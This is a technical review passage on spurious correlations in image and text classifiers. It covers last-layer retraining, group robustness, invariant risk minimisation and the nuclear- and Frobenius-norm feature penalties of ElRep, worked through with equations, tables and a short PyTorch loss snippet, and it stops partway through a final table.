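Fitting the head to held-out data matters a great deal on some datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to a balanced subset of the training examples instead, worst-group accuracy was only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. They argue that the backbone has already adapted to the minority examples in its training set, so the features of those examples differ from the features of new ones. To test this, they removed the minority examples from the backbone's training data and used them only to fit the head. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, but barely changed on Waterbirds.

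### What later work has added

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to compare backbones. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. With a new head on each backbone, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, none of the robust training methods they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points once all the backbones had new heads. Group DRO apparently improves the head much more than the features.

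They found something similar for weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of a network's weights. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy with the original head, about five points below the best setting, but the highest with a new head. A penalty can therefore raise worst-group accuracy without improving the features. Wen and colleagues based ElRep on the finding that ERM learns both kinds of feature and the head overweights the spurious ones. If ElRep scored higher with the original head, we could not tell from that alone whether its features were any better.

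Other researchers then reported that a new head helps even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the reason was *neural collapse*, in which long training draws the features of each class towards a single point. If so, the majority group would largely determine where that point lies, and held-out data, whose features had not collapsed, would allow a fairer head. But the training data's features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual training.

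Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the backbone's training data and the head's held-out data, keeping the size of each set fixed. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on both sets together. The new head did clearly better than this network only when its data were better balanced than the backbone's, and did worse when they were less balanced. The head's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

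So most of the improvement comes from balancing the data, and retraining only the final layer is a way to do this that takes little compute. Hill and colleagues argue that methods without group labels also succeed because they balance the data. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first network did badly, many of which come from minority groups. But equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

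### Minority features vary more

Even if the features contain the information a head needs, they may be harder to classify for one group than for another. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, measured how widely the features of each group spread around their mean. For a group g with n_g examples, feature vectors h_i and mean feature vector h̄_g, the covariance matrix is

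$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(h_i - \bar h_g)(h_i - \bar h_g)^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue of a group's feature covariance matrix, λ₁, is the variance along the direction in which the group's features vary most. For each class, the researchers divided λ₁ of the minority group by λ₁ of the majority group. They used the image network ConvNeXt-V2 Nano for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT Small for CivilComments and MultiNLI. They balanced the classes during training, so class size could not explain the differences.

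Over three runs per dataset, the ratio was at least 1 for every class, except in one run for the non-blond class on CelebA. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. The pattern holds only within a class, because a majority group in one class can have larger eigenvalues than a minority group in the other. The group with the largest eigenvalue overall was always a minority group, though not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

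A linear head turns this spread into errors. In a two-class problem, let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The variance of the score within a group is then

$$w^\top \Sigma_g\, w \;\le\; \lambda_1\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

with equality when w points along the direction of greatest spread. Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a mean of 2. If the standard deviation is 1, the head misclassifies 2.3% of the group. If it is 2, which corresponds to a fourfold eigenvalue when w points in that direction, the head misclassifies 15.9%. If w is perpendicular to that direction, the extra variance has no effect, so the harm depends on the head as well as the features.

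Some of the measured imbalance may come from group size. The largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix is biased upward, especially in small samples. For n examples with d independent features of unit variance, it is about (1 + √(d/n))². The two waterbird groups have 56 and 1,057 examples, so 500 such features would give values of about 15.9 and 2.8, although the true value is 1 for both. The bias is smaller for real features, which vary mainly along a few directions, and the smallest groups in the other three datasets have at least a thousand examples. Comparing equal-sized samples from both groups would still make the finding more convincing, especially on Waterbirds.

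### Training a new head on biased data

DFR gives the backbone a head trained on balanced data. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, asked what happens when the new head trains on biased data instead. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify hair colour on CelebA, froze the backbones and fitted three linear classifiers to each:

- a new hair-colour head trained on the ordinary, biased training set
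- a new hair-colour head trained on group-balanced validation data
- a *probe*, which is a separate classifier trained to predict gender from the features

They trained each backbone with and without a centroid penalty, which pulls the average features of men and women with the same hair colour towards each other. The penalty needs gender labels for the training images. The table shows how the results changed when they added the penalty. The first three columns of results give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives the probe's overall accuracy, all averaged over three runs.

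| Training method | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% → 54.6% | 40.0% → 44.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7% → 61.7% | 44.8% → 60.0% | 80.2% → 82.6% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% → 82.2% | 36.5% → 42.2% | 81.3% → 79.6% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| DFR | 80.6% → 81.9% | 42.2% → 44.4% | 80.2% → 79.8% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
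| DebiAN | 64.4% → 65.4% | 45.4% → 52.6% | 80.0% → 79.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% → 88.0% | 40.7% → 64.1% | 81.3% → 84.4% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

Learning from Failure trains a second network mainly on examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. DebiAN uses a pair of networks to discover and reduce unknown biases.

Group DRO scored 86.3% with its original head, but a new head trained on biased data over the same backbone scored 40.7%, almost the same as ERM's 40.0%. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO mainly improves the head. New heads trained on balanced data scored between 80% and 83% on all six backbones trained without the penalty, so each of these backbones had learned useful features for hair colour.

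Adding the centroid penalty to group DRO raised the biased head's score by 23.4 points to 64.1%, a large gain compared with the standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5 points between runs. Adding it to ERM raised the score by 4.6 points, which is within the noise.

The probe's accuracy for gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. A probe that always predicted "woman" would score about 58%, the share of CelebA images that show women, so the features still contained some information about gender. Removing gender information does not fully explain why the heads did better. The penalised DFR backbone had a lower probe accuracy than the penalised group DRO backbone (67.5%), yet its biased head reached only 44.4%.

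Deng and colleagues caution that a probe's success shows that gender is recoverable from the features, not that the original head uses it. They add that a lower probe score does not show that the penalty erased gender, because two groups can have the same average features and still differ in other ways. The biased and balanced heads used different optimisers as well as different data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of bias alone. Changes in margins, or in how well the features represent hair colour, could also have contributed to the gain. The experiments do not compare the penalty with closely related feature penalties, so they cannot show that it is better.

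The protection also depended on keeping the backbone frozen. When Deng and colleagues continued ordinary ERM training of the whole network for 30 epochs, worst-group accuracy for group DRO fell to 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. DFR was an exception. It ended at 43.7% without the penalty and 63.5% with it, but the penalised runs had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

The penalty can also remove useful information. On the penalised DebiAN backbone, a probe for whether a person's mouth was open lost 13.2 points, although this attribute has a correlation of only 0.1 with gender. When the researchers trained new heads to recognise smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy for group DRO from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered it for three other methods.

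### Which failures a new head can repair

Training a new final layer can fix the classifier when the features distinguish the classes within every group and balanced data are available for the training. The standard Waterbirds and CelebA experiments meet both conditions, but the Waterbirds results depend largely on pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new final layer on an ImageNet backbone that they had not trained on Waterbirds. When they trained the backbone from random weights instead, a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On the much larger CelebA dataset, the same procedure raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

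A very strong correlation can also keep a network from learning the core features well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on a five-class version of ColorMNIST. When colour was not linked to class, its worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Correlation between colour and class | ERM | With a new head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
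| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The new head recovered most of the lost accuracy at a correlation of 95%, but accuracy was still 14 to 17 points short at the two highest correlations. This is roughly what one would expect from gradient starvation.

In a harder test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit matched the label in every training image. A new head fitted to this network's features classified the photographs about as well as one fitted to the features of a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4%. Training with the photographs had therefore added little information about vehicles to the features, and fitting a new head on balanced data could not supply the missing information.

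Sometimes the last-layer features are inadequate, but earlier layers contain the missing information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks can discard important attributes towards the last layer. They trained a new head on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

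In the remaining case, the head has to train on biased data, either because no balanced data is available or because someone will reuse the backbone later. The features can then contain all the information needed to predict hair colour and still lead to a poor classifier, as the group DRO backbone's did. Changing the features can help here. ElRep added to ERM falls under this case because its head and backbone learn from the same imbalanced examples.

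## How does targeting correlations between features differ from seeking invariant features?

To learn better features, a training method needs some way to tell the bird from the background. One line of research compares data from several sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, while the shape of a cow indicates a cow in both. Each source of data is an *environment*, and a feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

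### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a backbone φ on which one head w is the best possible head in every training environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images in one environment and 80% in another. A head that receives only the background should give an image of water a 95% probability of "waterbird" in the first environment and 80% in the second, so no single head is best in both. If the head receives only the bird's shape instead, the same head can be best in both.

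A small regression example shows why ordinary training fails to find the invariant feature. Let X₁ have variance σ², let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the weight on X₂ changes from 0.91 to 0.95. X₂ is the more accurate predictor in both environments, but a regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in every environment.

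The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalised version called IRMv1, in which φ outputs the score directly and the head is the constant 1:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\varphi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\varphi)\big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The penalty is zero when making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment.

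A related method, V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Distribution-matching methods such as DANN instead push the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this can enforce the wrong invariance. If waterbirds are more common in one environment than another, features that identify waterbirds should have different distributions in the two.

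All these methods need data from several environments, usually with a label for each example's environment. Some methods for graph data infer the environments by clustering, but *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that the clusters may not match the real environments, and cites a proof that recovering the real ones requires outside information. ZIN, a method that *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on, learns weights for the environments and needs no explicit division of the data.

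### Does seeking invariance beat ordinary training?

The main criticism of these methods is that they often do no better than ERM. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) model the input as a mixture of core features and features that vary with the environment. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant classifier when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features. Two collections of bird photographs would therefore be enough only if the backgrounds varied along a single dimension, but real backgrounds differ in colour, texture and much else.

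For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that nearly minimises the penalised IRM objective and behaves like the invariant classifier on the training environments. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on almost every example. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but training might not find it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) examines the gap between IRM and its practical version. It reduces ColorMNIST to two binary inputs, the digit's shape and its colour. In one case, the shape matches the label in 75% of examples, while the colour matches it in 90% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other. ERM predicts from the colour, so it is wrong on 90% of test examples when the colour matches the label in only 10% of them. Both versions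 of IRM use only the shape and remain 75% accurate.

In another case, the shape matches the label in 90% of the examples, and the colour matches it in 80% of one training environment and 75% of the other. IRM again uses only the shape, but the practical version also uses the colour. On a test set with the colours mostly reversed, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version. All three still predict the class that the shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which proposes a new way to optimise IRM, the practical version can fail to ignore the colour when the shape contradicts the label in fewer than about 15% of examples, even with infinitely many environments.

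Benchmark results for invariance methods have also been discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), carefully tuned ERM matched or beat eight rival methods on data from unseen environments. In *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023) list average accuracies over five image datasets: 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM, 61.9% for V-REx and 62.6% for DANN. Of these invariance methods, only CORAL, which matches feature covariances, beat ERM, at 64.5%. Nearly all of the shortfall for IRM and V-REx comes from DomainNet, where they scored about seven points below ERM. Their averages on the other four datasets are within half a point of ERM's.

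Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most of these benchmarks are the wrong test. If relying on spurious features reduced accuracy in the test environment, models with higher in-distribution accuracy should not reliably have higher accuracy there. On most popular benchmarks they do, which suggests that the spurious correlations do not change in a harmful way between training and test. If so, ERM has no disadvantage on these benchmarks for other methods to correct.

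Average accuracy can also hide the harm from spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower test accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contain more than half of the test set. Chance is a poor explanation for subsets that large, although a search like this is likely to find some subsets by chance.

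These replies weaken the evidence against invariance methods but provide no evidence for them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, CelebA and ColorMNIST, where the shift is clearly harmful, most existing methods generalised poorly when unlabelled test-environment data were scarce, and some did worse than ERM. The paper says distribution matching failed because it tends to align backgrounds instead of birds. The theoretical objections also remain. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) finds that, under an objective based on feature geometry, features can share an optimal geometry across environments without having a stable relation to the label.

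### The head, the wing and the background

Wen and colleagues instead object that work on invariant features "overlooks the potential harm of spurious correlations between features". They illustrate this with a photograph of a long-tailed jaeger, a seabird, on a land background. They compare three networks using Grad-CAM heat maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a class score. The ERM network's map covers parts of the background as well as the bird. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the map concentrates on the head and partly misses the wing. With both of ElRep's penalties, it covers the head and the wing about equally.

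Correlation between features can mean three things here, and each causes a different failure. The bird can be correlated with the background, the bird's head can be correlated with its wing, or several of the network's features can be near copies of one another.

In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between the type of bird and the type of background is 0.87. Because the background correlates with the label, it must also correlate with features of the bird, such as its head and wing. This correlation between features is therefore the familiar cause of errors on the minority groups.

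Earlier work did not overlook this kind of correlation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a network associates water with the label "dog" because dogs and water appear together in its training images. Their method, StableNet, gives each training example a weight, chosen to make every pair of features as independent as possible:

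$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i<j} \big\lVert \hat\Sigma_{ij}(w) \big\rVert_F^2$$

Here Σ̂_ij(w) is the weighted covariance matrix between random cosine functions of features i and j, so it can detect non-linear dependence as well as linear correlation. The network then trains on the weighted loss, and the two steps alternate. StableNet needs no environment labels. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) uses the same kind of weighting. On Waterbirds, giving the four groups equal total weight would reduce the correlation between bird type and background to zero.

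Weighting cannot break the correlation between a seabird's head and its wing, because every seabird has both. A network can classify images of seabirds well using only one of these features. Wen and colleagues expect a nuclear-norm penalty to encourage the network to do so, much as the lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of regression weights, tends to keep one of two highly correlated variables. They add the Frobenius-norm penalty so that the network keeps both features, by analogy with the elastic net.

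Suppose the head, wing and background each have a value of +1 if they indicate a waterbird, −1 if they indicate a landbird and 0 if they are not visible. One classifier computes head + 0.3 × background, and another computes 0.5 × head + 0.5 × wing + 0.3 × background. Both predict "waterbird" when the result is positive.

| Image of a waterbird | Head only | Head and wing |
|---|---|---|
| On water, head visible | 1.3 | 1.3 |
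| On land, head visible | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| On water, head hidden | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| On land, head hidden | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The two classifiers behave the same when the bird's head is visible. When the head is hidden, the classifier that ignores the wing can use only the background, so it misclassifies the waterbird on land. Ordinary worst-group accuracy would reveal this weakness only if the test set contained enough birds with hidden heads. Wen and colleagues did not test their networks on such images.

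A penalty that keeps correlated features may also keep the background, since it too is correlated with the bird's head. Wen and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the elastic net keeps two positively correlated features in some cases where the lasso drops one. The proof requires only that both features have positive weights without a penalty, so it applies to a head and a background as well as to a head and a wing. In their simulated data, replacing the lasso with the elastic net raised the share of core features with a non-zero weight from 51% to 65%, but also raised the share of spurious features from 32% to 44%. Some earlier lasso-based methods that Zhang and colleagues cite instead discourage selecting highly correlated features together. This makes sense if one of the features is the background, but it loses useful information if both belong to the bird.

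Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can represent the same simple cue in many of its features. They trained a small network to distinguish the digits 1 and 5, with the 1s in shades of red and the 5s in shades of green. Of its 32 last-layer features, 26 had a correlation above 0.9 with colour, and only four were that strongly correlated with shape. The network was 99.9% accurate on new images with the same colours, but 59.1% accurate when the colours were random.

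The copies matter because a head that minimises its weight norm can spread weight across them. If a background feature and a bird feature are equally reliable in training and neither is copied, the max-margin classifier gives each a weight of 1. If the background appears in d features and the bird in one, every feature gets a weight of 2/(d + 1). With d = 5, the background has a total weight of 1.67 and the bird 0.33. The head gives the bird too little weight even though the features contain the information about it.

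Addepalli and colleagues reduced this effect by training a new head so that a second small network could reconstruct the features from the head's output. Accuracy with random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, although the features did not change. Low rank alone would not remove the copies, since a matrix with 26 identical columns has rank one.

Wen and colleagues mostly consider correlations like the one between a bird's head and its wing. Their thought experiment concerns two strongly correlated features that are equally important for predicting the label. But the poor accuracy on minority groups that motivates their paper comes mainly from the correlation between bird and background.

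### How much the picture proves

The heat maps fit the account of the head and the wing, but they show only one bird. Grad-CAM can also mislead. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image network that could not use the bottom 24% of each image, and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of that area. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal feature maps using one coefficient per map, even if later layers ignore part of the map.

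This error should not affect a standard ResNet-50, which Wen and colleagues used for Waterbirds, because it averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before the final linear layer. But each position in those maps depends on a large area of the image, so a bright patch over a bird's wing may partly reflect the bird's head.

Other kinds of heat map have produced false alarms. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods, not including Grad-CAM, on networks whose reliance on an artificial cue had been measured. The methods could detect a visible cue that the user already knew about, but they sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the network did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods.

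One could test this directly by covering the heads in all the test images, then the wings, and comparing how much accuracy networks lose with one penalty and with both. If Wen and colleagues are right, covering the heads should reduce accuracy less for the network with both penalties.

### The same goal with different information

Targeting correlations between features differs from seeking invariant features mainly in how a method decides which features to keep, so the contrast is smaller than the complaint suggests. Wen and colleagues also want a representation that preserves invariant features and removes spurious ones. ElRep extends the nuclear-norm penalty of Shi and colleagues, who share that goal.

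IRM compares environments and rejects features whose relation to the label changes. The nuclear-norm penalty relies on Shi and colleagues' hypothesis that spurious features are less correlated with the label than core features are. If so, the classification loss should preserve the core features while the penalty removes the rest.

The hypothesis is false in ColorMNIST, where colour predicts the pooled training labels better than shape does, so a method that keeps the more predictive feature will keep colour. Nothing in the pooled data identifies shape as the core feature, because the data would look the same if colour were the core feature and shape the spurious one. Environment labels make it possible to tell the two apart, because only colour's accuracy changes between environments.

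On Waterbirds the hypothesis is more plausible, since the bird determines the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time. The training set is also a single pool without environment labels, so IRM has no environments to compare, while a feature penalty doesn't need any. ElRep's experiments did use some group labels, however, because Wen and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Shi and colleagues instead chose their models by overall accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

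## How do nuclear-norm and Frobenius-norm penalties on the last layer work?

Both penalties act on the *representation matrix*, which has one row for each image in a batch and one column for each last-layer feature. The nuclear-norm penalty shrinks this matrix and removes its weak directions entirely, while the Frobenius-norm penalty shrinks all directions by the same proportion.

### Singular values and the two norms

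Take a batch of two images with two features each:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The first term holds what the two images have in common, and the second holds the difference between them. Any matrix Z splits up in the same way:

$$Z=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

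Each v_k is a direction in feature space, and u_k gives how far each image lies along it. All these vectors have length 1. The v_k are at right angles to one another, and so are the u_k. The sizes σ_k are the *singular values*, which are 3 and 1 for A. The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values.

The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values, and the squared *Frobenius norm* is the sum of their squares:

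$$\lVert Z\rVert_*=\sum_k\sigma_k,\qquad \lVert Z\rVert_F^2=\sum_k\sigma_k^2=\sum_{i,j}Z_{ij}^2$$

For A, the nuclear norm is 4 and the squared Frobenius norm is 10. The squared Frobenius norm also equals the sum of the squared entries, so computing it doesn't require the singular value decomposition.

Minimising the rank of a matrix directly is intractable in general, so Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, minimise the nuclear norm instead. The nuclear norm is the best convex approximation to the rank for matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. They prove that minimising it finds the lowest-rank solution to many random systems of linear equations. That guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network, because the network's features are not a linear function of its weights.

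Lowering a singular value by 0.01 lowers the nuclear norm by 0.01, whether the singular value is 3 or 0.1. The same change lowers the squared Frobenius norm by about 0.06 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The nuclear-norm penalty therefore pulls on a weak direction with constant force until its singular value reaches zero, whereas the force from the Frobenius-norm penalty weakens as the singular value shrinks.

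Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, prove an exact version of this. Suppose we want a matrix X that stays close to A but has a small nuclear norm, and so minimise ½‖X − A‖²_F + τ‖X‖_*. The solution subtracts τ from every singular value of A and sets any that would become negative to zero. If we also add μ‖X‖²_F, the singular values of the solution are

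$$\frac{\max(\sigma_k-\tau,\,0)}{1+2\mu}$$

The table applies this to A with τ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

| Penalty | Singular values | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Nuclear norm | 2, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 1.5, 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Both | 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The nuclear-norm penalty removed a direction by making the two columns identical, but both features are still there. Adding the Frobenius-norm penalty did not restore the lost direction, because its singular value was zero and dividing zero by 2 still gives zero. If the Frobenius-norm penalty preserves useful features in a network, it must do so by interacting with the classification loss.

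### The two losses

Shi and colleagues start from the idea of adding the rank of the features to the training loss, and then replace the rank with the nuclear norm. With L for the average classification loss and Φ(X) for the representation matrix of a batch X, they minimise

$$L+\lambda\,\lVert\Phi(X)\rVert_*$$

Their default λ is 0.01, and their random search covers values from about 0.003 to 0.03. ElRep adds the squared Frobenius norm:

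$$L+\lambda_1\lVert\Phi(X)\rVert_*+\lambda_2\lVert\Phi(X)\rVert_F^2$$

Wen and colleagues choose λ₁ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and λ₂ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. L can be the ERM loss or another loss, such as that of group DRO. In PyTorch, the whole loss takes four lines:

```python
z = backbone(images)
loss = cross_entropy(head(z), labels)
loss = loss + lam1 * torch.linalg.svdvals(z).sum()
loss = loss + lam2 * (z ** 2).sum()
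```

Without the last line, this is the loss of Shi and colleagues.

Suppose that each of 32 images has a feature vector of Euclidean length 10. The squared Frobenius norm is then 3,200, which adds between 0.03 and 0.32 to the loss over ElRep's range of λ₂. The nuclear norm ranges from 57, if all the vectors point the same way, to 320, if they are all at right angles to each other. With ElRep's values of λ₁, it adds between 0.006 and 0.32. For comparison, the classification loss of an even guess between two classes is 0.69.

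The right strengths also depend on the batch size, because the classification loss is an average over images and the two norms are not. Repeating every image in a batch doubles the squared Frobenius norm and multiplies the nuclear norm by √2, but leaves the classification loss unchanged. A larger batch therefore strengthens both penalties, the Frobenius penalty more than the nuclear-norm penalty.

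### One training step

A training step with ElRep adds little to an ordinary one:

1. The backbone turns the batch into a representation matrix Z. With 32 images and a ResNet-50, Z has 32 rows and 2,048 columns.
2. The head turns each row into class scores, which give the classification loss.
3. The program computes the singular values of Z and adds the two penalties.
4. It computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to Z and passes it back through the backbone.
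5. It updates the weights of the backbone and the head. The penalties act directly only on the backbone, because the head's weights do not appear in them.

If all the singular values are positive, the gradient in the fourth step is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}+\sum_k\left(\lambda_1+2\lambda_2\sigma_k\right)u_kv_k^\top$$

For the matrix A, the gradient of the nuclear norm is the identity matrix. A gradient descent step therefore lowers the two diagonal entries from 2 towards 1 and leaves the other entries unchanged, so the two images become more alike. The gradient of the squared Frobenius norm is 2A, so a descent step shrinks all four entries by the same factor.

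The two penalties shrink a singular value σ_k equally strongly when σ_k = λ₁/(2λ₂). The nuclear-norm penalty is stronger below this threshold, and the Frobenius-norm penalty is stronger above it. With ElRep's ranges for λ₁ and λ₂, the threshold can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 50.

The singular value decomposition of a 32 × 2,048 matrix takes a small multiple of two million operations, far fewer than the four billion or so that a ResNet-50 needs to process one image. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) warn in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* that the computation grows with the cube of the matrix size, which makes it impractical for the huge matrices they study.

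Neither loss subtracts the average feature vector before computing the norms. ResNet-50's last-layer features cannot be negative, so much of the largest singular value comes from this average. The penalties therefore shrink the average as well as the differences between images' features.

### What changes with a small batch

Shi and colleagues assume that the batch contains more images than there are features. In their theory, each feature with a non-zero scale then adds one to the rank, so lowering the rank means dropping features. However, the network has 2,048 features, while their default batch has 32 images and they search batch sizes only up to 64.

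A matrix with 32 rows has rank at most 32, even if all 2,048 features are in use. With so few rows, the nuclear norm measures how many different directions the feature vectors of the images in the batch take up. A network can lower it by making these vectors more alike, as in the example with A, without switching off any feature.

The nuclear norm penalizes rare directions more per image than common ones. Suppose k images in a batch each have a component of size a along some direction, and the other images have none. If this direction is orthogonal to all the others, its singular value is a√k, so each of the k images adds a/√k to the nuclear norm. A direction shared by 16 images therefore adds a quarter as much per image as a direction found in only one. The squared Frobenius norm increases by a² per image in both cases.

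On Waterbirds, only about 31% of random batches of 32 images contain any waterbirds on land. If the network needs a special feature to recognise these birds, the nuclear norm imposes nearly the full penalty on that feature. The penalty is equally high for a direction that the network uses to memorise a single image, where it is more desirable.

### The lasso and the elastic net

Wen and colleagues' proposition about the lasso and the elastic net can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The lasso adds λ₁ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the squared error, and the elastic net also adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights.

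Let two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ > 0, and let neither be correlated with any other feature. Without a penalty, least squares gives them the weights θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, with 0 < θ̂₁ < θ̂₂. Apart from a constant, the part of the elastic-net objective that involves these features is

$$\tfrac12(\theta_1-\hat\theta_1)^2+\tfrac12(\theta_2-\hat\theta_2)^2+\rho(\theta_1-\hat\theta_1)(\theta_2-\hat\theta_2)+\lambda_1(|\theta_1|+|\theta_2|)+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$$

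If both weights are positive at the minimum, both derivatives are zero there:

$$(1+\lambda_2)\theta_1+\rho\theta_2=\hat\theta_1+\rho\hat\theta_2-\lambda_1$$

$$\rho\theta_1+(1+\lambda_2)\theta_2=\rho\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2-\lambda_1$$

Solving for θ₁ shows that the weaker feature keeps a positive weight exactly when λ₁ is below

$$c=\frac{(1+\lambda_2-\rho^2)\,\hat\theta_1+\lambda_2\rho\,\hat\theta_2}{1+\lambda_2-\rho}$$

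Setting λ₂ = 0 gives the lasso's threshold, (1 + ρ)θ̂₁. The elastic net's threshold is higher by

$$\frac{\lambda_2\,\rho\,(\hat\theta_2-\hat\theta_1)}{1+\lambda_2-\rho}$$

The difference is positive, so the elastic net keeps both features whenever the lasso does, and sometimes when the lasso drops one. The difference grows with the correlation and with λ₂, and shrinks to zero as the two least-squares weights approach each other, because the lasso then drops both features at almost the same point.

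For example, let ρ = 0.9, θ̂₁ = 0.4, θ̂₂ = 0.6 and λ₂ = 0.5.

| | Drops the weaker feature at | Drops the stronger feature at | Weights at λ₁ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
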